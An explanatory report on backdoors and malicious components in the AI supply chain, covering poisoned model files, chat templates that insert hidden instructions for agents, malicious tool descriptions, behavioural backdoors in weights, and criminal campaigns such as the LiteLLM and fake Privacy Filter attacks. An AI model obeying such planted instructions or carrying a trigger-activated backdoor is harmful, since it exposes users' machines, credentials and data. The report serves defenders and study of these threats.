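# Backdoors in the AI supply chain and why attackers plant them

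## What an AI supply chain is and what counts as a backdoor in it

An AI supply chain is everything that an AI application takes from others: the trained model, its configuration files, the software libraries around it, the add-ons that let it act, the data behind it and the tools used to assemble the application. Each of these parts is a component. Developers use other people's components largely because of cost. Training a model from scratch takes large resources, as Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *PICKLEBALL*, so engineers and companies download trained models and run them as they are or adapt them. This also helps attackers, because someone who plants hidden code or behaviour in a component can reach every user who installs it, and the users themselves bring it past their own defences.

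### The components of an AI application

Take a small company that builds an assistant to answer customers' emails and look up their orders. Its own programmers may write only a thin layer of code. Underneath that layer lie:

- Weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.
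- Settings files, which describe the model's structure and vocabulary. With them usually comes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads.
- Packages, the software libraries that load and run the model, such as PyTorch. They come from a package registry, a public store of libraries; PyPI serves Python and npm serves JavaScript.
- Add-ons for agents. An agent, as Chu (2026) defines it in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, is a system built on a language model that keeps track of its state, makes plans and acts through tools such as web browsers, file systems and payment services. Add-ons supply those tools or the instructions for using them. The Next Web (2026) describes one public registry of such "skills", ClawHub, which serves the agent OpenClaw.
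- Data, meaning both the datasets for training and fine-tuning and the documents that the application searches when it answers.
- Build tools, including the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes software and often holds the publishing keys.

Most of these components have suppliers of their own, so the suppliers form a chain. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba trains the Qwen models, but many people who run Qwen at home never download anything from Alibaba. The Japanese technology site @IT explains in *Hugging FaceのローカルLLMモデル名「Q4_K_M」「A3B」の読み方と失敗しない選び方* that volunteers and other companies compress the official weights, convert them to a format that suits a personal computer and publish the result from their own accounts. The user then depends on Alibaba, on whoever converted the weights and on the developers of the program that opens the file.

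### From download to running program

What a component can do to a machine depends on when the machine uses it. Suppose a developer wants to run an open-weight model as a coding agent on a laptop.

First, a library on the developer's laptop requests the model by name and copies its files from a model hub, a site where anyone can publish and download models. At this point only the library's code is running, and the model's files are only stored on the disk. But a repository (the folder in which a hub keeps a model's files) may also contain ordinary scripts and a description page that recommends running them. If the developer runs them, the uploader's code executes immediately, so an attacker hardly needs the model.

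Next the program loads the weights into memory. What else happens depends on the file format. Loading a pickle, a Python file format, runs any function calls its author put in it. A safetensors file stores weights without executable instructions. GGUF, a format for running models locally, stores weights, settings and a chat template in one file. Programs that open a GGUF file read only the byte ranges listed in its header, as Düzgün (2026) describes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, on the security site Malspark. Some models also need Python code written by their publisher. The loading option `trust_remote_code` lets that code run on the developer's machine.

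The developer now types a request. Before each reply, the program passes the whole conversation through the chat template, which the publisher or a later converter wrote. Many local programs run the template in a restricted engine that does not use Python, so the template normally cannot reach the operating system. It can still add text that never appears in the chat window.

Then the model generates an answer. Strictly speaking, the laptop executes only the runtime's arithmetic at this step, multiplying the weights by numbers that represent the text. The weights contain no commands that a reviewer could find and delete. But they determine which words come out, so the people who trained them, last altered them or supplied the training data influence every answer.

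A coding agent also calls tools. The model produces text that names a tool and its inputs, and the agent software reads that text and runs the tool, often with the developer's permissions. The add-on's author supplies both the tool's code and its description. The agent software puts the description in the model's prompt so that the model can pick the right tool. Chu warns of malicious tool servers whose descriptions contain hidden instructions for sending out private data.

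A stranger's code can therefore run on the laptop during loading and tool calls. During rendering and generation, a stranger's text or numbers only affect the model's output, which cannot harm the laptop until something acts on it.

### Backdoors, footholds and their neighbours

A code backdoor is hidden code that gives an attacker access to the machine that runs it. For example, a model file can, when loaded, connect the victim's computer to the attacker's and accept commands from it. Kellas and colleagues list such "reverse shells" among the payloads that researchers have found in models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub.

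A behavioural backdoor is hidden model behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored coding model might normally write sound code but insert a security flaw when the request contains a certain phrase.

A foothold is any first access, even if temporary, that an attacker can use or sell, including stolen credentials. HiddenLayer's *Malware found in trending Hugging Face repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter* describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and included a script that installed an infostealer. This type of malware collects passwords, session cookies, keys and wallets and sends them to an attacker. Once the attacker has the passwords, they don't need lasting access to the machine.

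Real cases mix these categories. In three of the models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face in November 2026, a trigger phrase makes the chat template insert a false system instruction to download and run a script. This is a behavioural backdoor until an agent obeys the instruction, after which the attacker's code runs on the machine.

The maker of a malicious component intends it to do harm, whereas a vulnerable component contains a mistake that somebody else can exploit. The software company JFrog documents a case that involves both. A malicious GGUF model file with a specially written chat template could run Python code on the user's machine, but only if the user opened it with a vulnerable version of the library llama-cpp-python, older than 0.2.72. JFrog knows of no other public case in which loading a GGUF file has this effect. Updating the library fixes the vulnerability, but an update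 can't repair a component that works as its author intended. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the fake OpenAI release on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised and reinstall the system.

It is hard to tell intent from a file. Hugging Face says in its *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog that code inside model weights is not always malicious. Kellas and colleagues describe a language-analysis model with over a million downloads that Hugging Face's own scanner flags for suspicious operations. To establish that the model was benign, they had to go through its operations by hand and then through the source code of the library that made it, which few users would do in response to a warning.

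In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page, and every installed component may be clean. A supply-chain attack, by contrast, sits in something the application's builder installed, so it is in place before the first user types anything and is still there after the conversation ends. Chu's survey puts the two in separate layers of an agent's architecture and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The formal claim depends on how the layers are drawn, but in practice a filter on what users type does not inspect the text that a template adds afterwards. An injected instruction in an installed add-on's tool description has features of both attacks, but classification depends on how the instruction got in, so this is a supply-chain attack.

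Chu also finds that researchers have written far more about prompt injection and jailbreaking than about supply-chain attacks on agents. But his search left out most company advisories and hacker-conference talks, where much of the evidence on malicious components appears.

### Thompson's compiler

Worry about backdoors is older than AI. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a backdoor that no one could find by reading the source code in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He built it into a compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into the binary file a machine runs.

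Thompson began by changing the C compiler. Whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it would produce a version that accepted a particular password known to Thompson as well as the correct one. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice the addition, so Thompson added a second rule. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each new version has to be compiled with an old one. The second rule recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both rules into the output. Thompson could then compile the altered source once, install the resulting binary as the official compiler, and delete his additions from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source with that binary would produce another bugged compiler, which would still add the backdoor to the login program.

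He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick would work in any program that handles other programs, and that the bug would be harder to detect in lower-level programs.

Thompson credited the idea to an earlier Air Force review of the Multics operating system. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later worked out a defence in his doctoral dissertation. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect binary. If both compilers are deterministic and the suspect compiler has no hidden backdoor, the two files match bit for bit.

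Thompson's problem applies to model weights better than Wheeler's answer does. An open-weight release is, in effect, all binary. As @IT notes, the term covers only the weights; the training data and training code often stay private. Even with both, few users could afford to repeat the training, and a repeat run would rarely produce identical weights. A buyer of ordinary software can at least ask for the source code, but weights usually have no equivalent. That leaves the question in the lecture's subtitle, whether to trust the people who made them.

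### How hubs and registries publish

Those people can be almost anyone. Hugging Face lists each model under an account name and a repository name, and Meta and Google publish there alongside hobbyists. The account name identifies the uploader, who may not be the model's developer. Opening many accounts is not very hard either. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that in late November 2026 JFrog found 175 accounts hosting 3,501 demo pages that led visitors towards malware. On PyPI and npm, too, any registered user can publish a package under any available name without a human reviewer's approval.

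According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, the hub scans every file each time a publisher commits a change. Results can take a few minutes, so a new file may briefly be online before its result is ready. If the scan flags a file as unsafe, the hub shows visitors a warning and advises the owner to remove it, but the page doesn't mention an automatic block on downloads. According to *Models Are Codes* (2024), the hub checks pickle files with an ordinary antivirus program and lists the outside functions each file refers to. The hub also shows results from two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI.

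The hub's operators do not present any of this as a guarantee. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* recommends loading models from trusted users and organisations and relying on signed commits, which tie a change to the holder of a cryptographic key. In 2024 Protect AI, which sells scanning, quoted the hub's documentation as saying that the checks were "not 100% foolproof" and that users remained responsible for deciding whether a file was safe.

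Users also have to trust a publisher's future releases, because programs commonly request a component by name without specifying a version. The usual installers for Python and JavaScript then fetch the newest release that fits the request, and Hugging Face's library fetches the current state of the repository. Bug fixes and harmful changes both arrive automatically this way. In the largest campaign in Düzgün's report, which depended on these automatic updates, an account published two models and later rewrote their chat templates under the same names. The defence is pinning, which fixes a dependency to one exact version or file hash so that later changes do not arrive automatically. Pinning cannot help if the pinned version was already harmful, and it holds back security fixes until someone changes the pin.

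### The size of Hugging Face

The hub holds too much for anyone to review by hand. Jiang (2025), writing for the security company Socket, reported over 2 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million demo applications in October 2025. Anews' *Silicon Valley’s Hugging Face hails Türkiye’s AI strategy as model for governments* (2026) reported over 2.4 million models and 18 million users by May 2026. Düzgün's scan of 26 November 2026 covered 3,273,389 public model repositories, roughly a third more than the May figure, though the two counts may use different rules. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on the hub in January 2026, a modest share of the total.

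Most of these uploads have hardly any users. When Kellas and colleagues measured traffic in March 2025, the hub held over 1.8 million models, but only 16,661 repositories, fewer than one in a hundred, had 1,000 or more downloads a month.

Düzgün found five malicious models among the 3.27 million. The number is small partly because it covers only GGUF models with tampered chat templates, not pickle files or behaviour trained into weights. Two of the five also had a malicious program appended to the file. Together they had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, but a download does not show that anyone ran the model, let alone that an attack succeeded. 黃 writes in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article for the Hong Kong news site HK01, that Hugging Face removed the models after a report, by which time they had 2,807 downloads.

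## Who attacks AI components and what they gain

Attackers make money from what a malicious component finds on the machine that runs it, or from what it can make that machine do, not from the download itself. AI developers are attractive targets because their computers often hold keys to paid models, cloud accounts, source code and customers' data, and sometimes have permission to publish software that other people install.

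### Keys to models and cloud accounts

A program that uses a commercial model sends a key, a long string of characters, with each request. The provider charges the key's account and normally asks for no other proof of identity, so anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense until the owner notices and cancels it. Keys to cloud accounts can be worth more because, depending on their permissions, a thief may be able to rent servers, read stored files or create further keys.

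Some components have access to many keys. LiteLLM, a Python library that criminals hijacked in March 2026, gives applications one interface to the models of many AI companies. The library therefore often has access to keys and other secret settings, according to researchers at the software security company Sonatype quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. An attacker who controls the library can collect these secrets without breaking into any AI company.

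The thief can then use the model or sell access to it, which security researchers call LLMjacking. The seller typically runs a proxy, a server that takes customers' requests, attaches a stolen key and passes them to the model. The customers never see the key, and the seller can switch to another key when the owner cancels the first.

The best-documented sellers belong to a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* (2025) describes the case as LLMjacking. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, which let the company seize a website the network depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), published that February, named four of the defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft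 said it had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

Microsoft divides the network into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote tools for bypassing the safeguards on AI services. The providers adapted these tools and supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price. The users made prohibited images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Customers were therefore paying both for model use billed to somebody else and for output that the AI service forbids. Access to forbidden output probably matters a good deal to the price, since a customer who only wanted cheap answers could run an open-weight model.

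Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* contains a plaintiff's allegations, not a court's findings. Some support came from suspected members of the network, several of whom emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another after the court unsealed the first filings. One email described a proxy with over 3,500 users and a criminal business that might be stealing millions from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Its sender may have wanted to get rivals into trouble, and Microsoft doesn't vouch for the numbers.

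According to Microsoft, the network's members collected keys that customers had left exposed in public places, rather than stealing them through poisoned components. The case is good evidence that stolen keys have buyers, but it doesn't show how many of the keys on sale come from supply-chain attacks.

Losses are harder to establish than the trade itself. Sysdig, the security company that coined the word LLMjacking in 2024, estimated that a victim could be charged more than $46,000 a day. This worst case assumed that the attacker used a costly model up to the account's limit in several regions at once. Prices and limits have changed, so the estimate is a poor guide to losses in 2026. It also measures the victim's bill, which is more than a reseller takes in by selling access at a discount.

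### Computing power

An attacker who can run code on a machine can make it mine cryptocurrency. The victim pays for the electricity or the rented server and the attacker keeps the coins.

In December 2024, an attacker inserted code into the build pipeline of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for recognising objects in images. The pipeline then published two versions, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, that installed a Monero cryptocurrency miner on users' machines. Two more malicious versions appeared on PyPI within days. The attacker's identity and earnings remain unknown.

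Mining was probably a poor use of this access. Monero is designed to be mined on ordinary processors, so the expensive graphics cards that AI developers own add little, and one office computer usually earns well under a dollar a day. The attacker needs thousands of machines to stay infected, but mining slows a machine down, which makes the infection easier to notice. However, mining is simple because it earns money without a buyer, a negotiation or a search through the victim's files. This may explain why an attacker who controlled a popular AI package for a few hours chose it.

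### Browser sessions and wallets

Infostealers, like the one in Privacy Filter, the fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face, take session cookies along with saved passwords. A website stores a session cookie in the browser when a user logs in, so that the user does not have to log in again on every page. A thief who copies the cookie can often use the account without the password or the second login code. The infostealer's operators may use the accounts themselves or sell the stolen data, for example to a gang that wants a way into the victim's employer.

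Cryptocurrency wallets need no buyer at all. Whoever has a wallet's secret key can transfer the coins, and no bank can reverse the transfer.

In June 2026, attackers targeted wallets by publishing malicious versions of more than 140 npm packages belonging to Mastra. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea* describes Mastra as an open-source tool for building AI applications and agents. Microsoft (2026) found that the malware searched the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers for 166 wallet extensions, copied the browsing history and listed the programs on the machine. It ran during installation, so even developers who installed a package but never used it were exposed.

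A list of wallets lets the attackers pick out which of their many victims are worth a person's time, but stealing from those wallets takes further steps. The malware also let them send more commands, and Microsoft saw them move on from automatic collection to working on some machines by hand. There they installed a second backdoor, set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore a system folder and created a service that started with the computer and had full control of it. Choda (2026), of the NHI Management Group, calls the malware a cryptocurrency stealer, which fits the attackers' apparent aim, but Microsoft's analysis doesn't give any amount stolen.

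### Confidential data and the Mercor breach

Attackers can make money from stolen data through extortion. They copy a company's files, publish a few as proof and demand money to keep the rest private. They do not need to understand the data or find a buyer, only to convince the company that publication would harm it.

Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Mercor's files could therefore expose its contractors and give competitors an idea of what an AI company was training its next model to do.

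On 24 March 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP published two versions of LiteLLM that collected credentials. PyPI stopped offering them within hours. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which wrongly describes LiteLLM as a code scanning tool, an intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. Stolen credentials would explain why the intruder still had access after the packages were gone, because removing a malicious package does not cancel the passwords and keys it has already sent out.

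When Mercor confirmed the breach, it told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, had already claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The gang published samples that appeared to contain internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan could not establish how the gang got the data, and Mercor did not answer questions about the claim. Unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and secret projects also circulated online.

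Mercor's customers reacted before anyone knew how much data had been taken. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal article of 23 April, reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed Meta had paused its work with Mercor and was investigating. By 23 April, at least seven class-action lawsuits had followed. The plaintiffs alleged that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputed the claims as speculative.

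Mercor (2026) published its own findings on 25 June. It said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that there was no evidence of fraudulent use. It also said that the effect on customers' information was very limited because many customers work on their own platforms, and that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us over the last few months."

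That last claim is hard to reconcile with other accounts of Meta. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta ended all work with Mercor after a security review. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, likewise wrote in July that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. Perhaps Mercor does not count Meta among the frontier labs. Mercor survived the loss and by July was in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion.

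Mercor lost a customer and faced lawsuits, neither of which directly earned the attackers money. Fear of such losses can make a company consider paying a ransom, but Mercor's June statements mention no ransom demand or payment. The breach is strong evidence that a poisoned AI package can lead to the theft of valuable data, but how much anyone earned from it is still unknown.

Model weights would be even more valuable to an attacker. Someone who stole the weights of a private model could run it without paying the developer, remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, or sell copies. None of the breaches described here led to a confirmed theft of weights. A developer's laptop seldom holds the weights of a large model, so a thief who started there would need to reach the servers that do, which cloud credentials would make easier. The thief would then have to copy out the weights, which can fill hundreds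 of gigabytes, without being noticed.

### Credentials that open the next project

A publishing credential lets its holder release software under a name that people already trust. An attacker who finds one on an infected machine can use it to reach thousands more victims, without creating a new package or persuading anyone to try it.

The Mastra campaign depended on one account. According to Choda, it belonged to a former contributor who had long since stopped working on the project but could still publish across Mastra's packages. Mastra's co-founder said the attackers used a token associated with the account to publish the malicious versions. A forgotten account is more useful to attackers than an active one because its owner is less likely to notice anything strange.

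Attackers can also keep their access after a victim replaces stolen credentials. Aqua, which makes the security scanner Trivy, disclosed an attack on 1 March 2026 and then replaced its credentials over several days. According to Aqua, as reported by Help Net Security, an attacker with one credential that still worked could have copied the new ones as they came into use. TeamPCP attacked Trivy on 19 March, then reached tools made by Checkmarx, another security company, on 23 March and LiteLLM on 24 March. Help Net Security also says that the group is believed to have put a worm into npm packages that spreads the attackers' backdoor to other packages by itself.

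AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* describes attackers who build trust by publishing something useful, fixing bugs for weeks or months and gaining users before they add anything harmful. It also describes packages that contain no malicious code but fetch part of their behaviour from a server the attacker controls, so every installed copy can turn malicious at once without a new release for anyone to inspect. Because the months of maintenance earn nothing, methods like these make sense only for an attacker who expects a large return later.

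### Influence over what a model writes

An attacker may want a model to keep working but with some of its answers changed. A backdoored coding model could leave many companies' products open to later attack. A shopping assistant could recommend the products of whoever paid for the change, and a government could make a model favour its own account of a war. The attacker could keep benefiting for as long as people use the model or anything fine-tuned from it.

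Making money from such a backdoor takes several steps, however. Users have to choose the altered model, the trigger has to occur in their work, somebody has to act on the answer, and the attacker has to profit from that action, perhaps months later. By contrast, an attacker can sell a stolen key on the day of the theft. This is probably why public reports of attacks mostly involve credentials and wallets, while evidence of influence comes mainly from experiments. The closest real case so far is Düzgün's set of models with tampered chat templates, but there the attacker used the model's output only to get an ordinary foothold.

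A state might accept the longer wait, because it doesn't need to profit from political influence. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence against state backdoors than against criminal ones, and a successful backdoor of this sort would leave few traces. Still, there is no good public evidence that anyone has gained money or power from a behavioural backdoor in a widely used model.

### TeamPCP and Lapsus$

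TeamPCP, a criminal group that became prominent in late 2025, specialises in planting malware in programmers' tools. Its LiteLLM malware targeted many kinds of credentials, so the group seems to collect credentials first and decide what to do with each victim later. According to a report in the trade publication Cybernews, cited by Nolan, TeamPCP has said publicly that it intends to work with ransomware and extortion groups against the companies it has reached.

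Researchers at the security company Wiz also believe that TeamPCP has begun to work with Lapsus$. Lapsus$ has different skills and is known for tricking people into giving up their login details, then using them to steal data. If the two groups do cooperate, TeamPCP would gather credentials and Lapsus$ would use them to extort victims. That would explain how Lapsus$ came to hold data from a LiteLLM victim, though nobody has confirmed this. Nolan compares the plan to a 2023 campaign in which the Cl0p gang used a flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer tool, to breach hundreds of organisations at once and spent months extorting them.

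Researchers at the security company Aikido found that TeamPCP also deployed a wiper, a program that destroys data, against machines in Iran. Wiping a machine earns no money, so some members may have political motives or enjoy the notoriety.

The attribution to TeamPCP is fairly firm for the LiteLLM attack but less certain for the others. Help Net Security wrote in March that the whole series "appears to have been orchestrated" by the group, basing this mainly on the attacks' shared pattern. "TeamPCP" is only a name that hackers use, and the reports don't identify the people behind it.

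### The North Korean group

Microsoft calls the group behind the Mastra campaign Sapphire Sleet and describes it as a North Korean state actor, active since at least March 2020. Other companies use names such as BlueNoroff and Stardust Chollima for the same or overlapping activity. The group mainly targets the finance sector, especially cryptocurrency, venture capital and blockchain companies, and its main purpose is to raise revenue by stealing cryptocurrency. It often approaches people on LinkedIn with links to malicious files or fake video meetings. Attacking software packages gives it access to many more machines than approaching people one by one, though most of the machines' owners may have nothing it wants.

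Amazon linked the same group to attacks on four npm packages in findings that MeriTalk dates to 29 July 2026. The attacks hit typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk in September 2025, and axios, which has more than 100 million weekly downloads, in March 2026. Amazon says the attackers got access to debug, chalk and axios by tricking a trusted maintainer. All four packages are general JavaScript libraries, not specifically AI components, though many AI applications include them. The group's clearest attack on AI developers is the one on Mastra.

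The companies differ in how confident they are. Amazon attributes the four attacks with medium confidence, based on similar methods, reused code and the servers that controlled the malware. Microsoft attributes the Mastra attack with high confidence. It had better evidence, because the attackers installed a second backdoor that Microsoft had already seen in earlier Sapphire Sleet campaigns, with the same control servers. Attribution of the Axios attack has the widest agreement. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package in Supply* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), written for Google, separately attributes it to North Korea. Microsoft also blames Sapphire Sleet, though it dates the attack to April and Google dates it to 31 March.

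Confidence levels like these express analysts' judgement, not a measured error rate. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence because the companies keep some of it private. All three sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in reporting attacks in general, but it is hard to see what any of them would gain by blaming this group over another.

### Operators without a name

For many malicious components, such as the fake Privacy Filter, investigators know what the malware does but not who runs it. Recognizing the malware often doesn't help much to identify the attacker, because infostealer developers commonly rent their programs to many customers, who find victims in their own ways.

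An attacker's motive is easier to infer than their identity. Malware that collects every password, cookie and wallet it can find suits someone who wants to sell in bulk, whereas a spy with a particular target would have reason to be more selective. This is only a rule of thumb, and a government could buy the stolen records from the criminal who collected them.

### Researchers' tests in the counts

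Some of the models flagged as malicious on public hubs are security researchers' experiments. To prove that loading a model can run code, a researcher may upload one that opens the calculator program or sends a short message to the researcher's own server. A scanner that looks for suspicious function calls flags these models as well as real attacks, because both contain the same kind of call. If a scanning company reports every flagged file as a malicious model, its count includes experiments and false alarms as well as attacks.

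The motive behind a single case can be hard to determine. In 2024 JFrog reported a model on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network. JFrog thought researchers might have made it, but objected that a proper test should not give anyone a working connection to a stranger's machine. The model belongs in a count of dangerous files because it would have exposed a victim whoever made it, but it is unclear whether it belongs in a count of criminal attacks.

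Analysts who look early can also easily mistake a real attack for a harmless experiment. Amazon thinks the typo-crypto attack, which had few downloads, was a rehearsal for the group's later and much larger campaigns. In the Mastra attack, the first version of the package that carried the malware was clean, and the malicious version followed about eighteen hours later. The most useful counts would therefore separate files that do damage from files that only show that code can run, and include the number that remain unexplained.

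| Actor | Component | Gain | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeamPCP | Trivy, Checkmarx tools, LiteLLM | Credentials, which lead to further projects and to companies' data | Fairly strong for LiteLLM; Help Net Security is more cautious about the whole series. The members' identities are unknown |
| Lapsus$ | None directly; Mercor links its breach to LiteLLM | Data for extortion | Mercor confirms the breach; Lapsus$ published samples, but its route to the data and any payment are unknown |
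| Sapphire Sleet (North Korea) | Mastra packages | Lists of cryptocurrency wallets and lasting control of some machines | High confidence from Microsoft; no public figure for money stolen |
| Sapphire Sleet (North Korea) | axios, debug, chalk and typo-crypto, all general libraries | Access to many machines, probably to steal money | Medium confidence from AWS; Google and Microsoft also blame North Korea for axios |
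| Storm-2139 | None; members collected exposed keys | Sale of access to AI models | Detailed allegations in Microsoft's civil case, with named defendants |
| Unknown attacker | Ultralytics package | Cryptocurrency from mining | Strong for the miner; identity and earnings unknown |
| Unknown infostealer operators | Fake Privacy Filter | Passwords, cookies, keys and wallets | HiddenLayer analysed the malware; the operators are unknown |
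| Security researchers | Test models on public hubs | Proof that an attack works | Often uncertain, because analysts have to infer intent from the file |

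## Getting a malicious component chosen

An attacker who has stolen a publisher's account can send malware straight to that publisher's users. Other attackers have to get people to choose a component from a publisher they don't know, or get their software to download it automatically. They persuade people by copying descriptions and faking popularity. To get software to download the component, they rely on its name, because programs request models and packages by name and rarely check who published them.

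### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that removes personal information from text (The Hacker News, 2026). By 7 May an account named Open-OSS was offering a model with the same name on Hugging Face. The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model and its uses, almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation.

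According to HiddenLayer, the attacker changed the instructions in the copy, adding a request to download the whole repository and run a script from it. People who try out new models often do this, so the request would not have looked strange.

The script, loader.py, began with decoy code that printed fake training output. A function whose name suggested a file check then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and secretly ran it. That command led to a second download, which requested administrator rights from Windows, set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the malware and started the infostealer. The attacker could replace the malware at any time by editing the text on the sharing site. Someone who read every file in the repository would have found a suspicious script but not the infostealer.

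The infostealer collected the usual passwords, cookies and wallets, along with Discord sessions and the settings of file-transfer programs. It also took a screenshot of each monitor. It worked only on Windows. On Linux and macOS the hidden command failed without an error message, so those users had no reason to report anything.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer calls these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated." The evidence that the likes were inflated is strong. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, but real users seem unlikely to account for most of them. The total works out at more than 13,000 an hour for an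 unknown publisher's copy of a model, on a hub where fewer than one repository in a hundred gets 1,000 downloads a month.

Fake users can still attract real ones by pushing a repository to the top of the list, where people looking for something new will see it.

Nobody has published the number of victims, and it can't be worked out from the download count, which includes the attacker's own requests. Real users who downloaded the files were harmed only if they ran the script on Windows. The malware also checked for signs of the virtual machines that security researchers use, so some runs may have stolen nothing. The best record of the victims is probably on the attacker-controlled server that received their data.

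HiddenLayer found six more repositories with almost the same script, all uploaded on 24 April by an account named anthfu. Their names imitated versions of popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Some accounts that had liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed anthfu, so the same people had probably been trying this method for about two weeks before the fake reached the trending list.

The campaign also has a weaker link to another one. A server that delivered the infostealer also delivered a program that contacted a control server known from a malicious npm package. According to The Hacker News, only the Chinese hacking group Silver Fox uses ValleyRAT, the malware in that package. HiddenLayer concludes from the shared servers that the campaigns are "possibly linked" and likely part of a broader supply-chain operation against open-source software. Shared servers are weak evidence for that,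 since criminals often rent or share them.

### Faked popularity

A developer who wants a compressed copy of a well-known model may find dozens, all from strangers. Comparing their downloads and likes is much faster than inspecting each copy, but those numbers are easy to fake. Anyone can open extra accounts to add likes and write a program that downloads the same file repeatedly.

The security company Check Point found unusually clear evidence of this in a campaign that pushed fake cryptocurrency trading and gambling tools. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals abused GitHub, YouTube and VirusTotal to push crypto-stealing malware* (2026) reports that the tools had more than 44,000 recorded downloads on SourceForge, a software download site. About 37,460 of these appeared to come from Android devices, although the tools ran only on Windows and macOS. Check Point suggests that the attackers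 may have used a farm of Android devices to raise the count. The attackers also ran at least six GitHub accounts, some of which appeared as contributors to one another's projects. Some of the malware also had favourable votes and comments on VirusTotal, a site where people check suspicious files against many antivirus programs.

JFrog's find of late November 2026 shows how far attackers can scale this up. The attackers linked their 3,501 Hugging Face demo pages, called Spaces, to 1,559 GitHub repositories. The GitHub accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars, which are similar to likes, or roughly 200 per repository. TechRadar reports that the attackers made more than 1,500 of the repositories within 11 hours on 29 and 30 November. Most of the Hugging Face accounts dated from the year before, although all their pages appeared on a single day. Older accounts look less suspicious than new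 ones, which may be why the attackers kept these in reserve.

JFrog counted at least three waves of such pages. GitHub had already removed about 500 repositories from one of the earlier waves. JFrog's researchers think the attackers expect each batch to last only a couple of days and have the next one ready by then. Removing the pages protects later visitors but does little to hinder the attackers.

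The pages advertised cheats and automation tools for games such as Roblox. Visitors went from the Space to GitHub and then to an outside website that imitated a software release page, where the attackers told them to paste a command into Windows. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026), one installer carried an infostealer. The 5,060 pages are therefore lures, not different malicious programs.

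Attackers can also copy a genuine project to exploit its reputation. The security company Netskope found criminals cloning well-known GitHub repositories for AI tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (2026). The copies kept the original front page and listed the original contributor, so a developer who checked who had written the code would have seen a real and respected name. The criminals usually hid the malware in an ordinary-looking subfolder or changed the download links in the installation instructions. Some of the fake tools used the names of Claude and ComfyUI, a program for generating images.

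### Hubs as web hosts

The attackers used Hugging Face Spaces as a free web host to reach players who wanted Roblox cheats. The players neither sought nor received a model. Hugging Face is attractive for this because its address looks respectable and a company that employs AI developers can't easily block it.

Other criminals have used the hub in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in October 2026 the security company Aikido found 42 phishing pages among the Spaces that imitated 28 brands, including Microsoft, PayPal and Netflix. At least 29 showed signs of having been built with DeepSite, Hugging Face's own AI website builder, and 23 had been online for more than a year. Aikido had no data on visitors, so it could not say how many people had entered their passwords.

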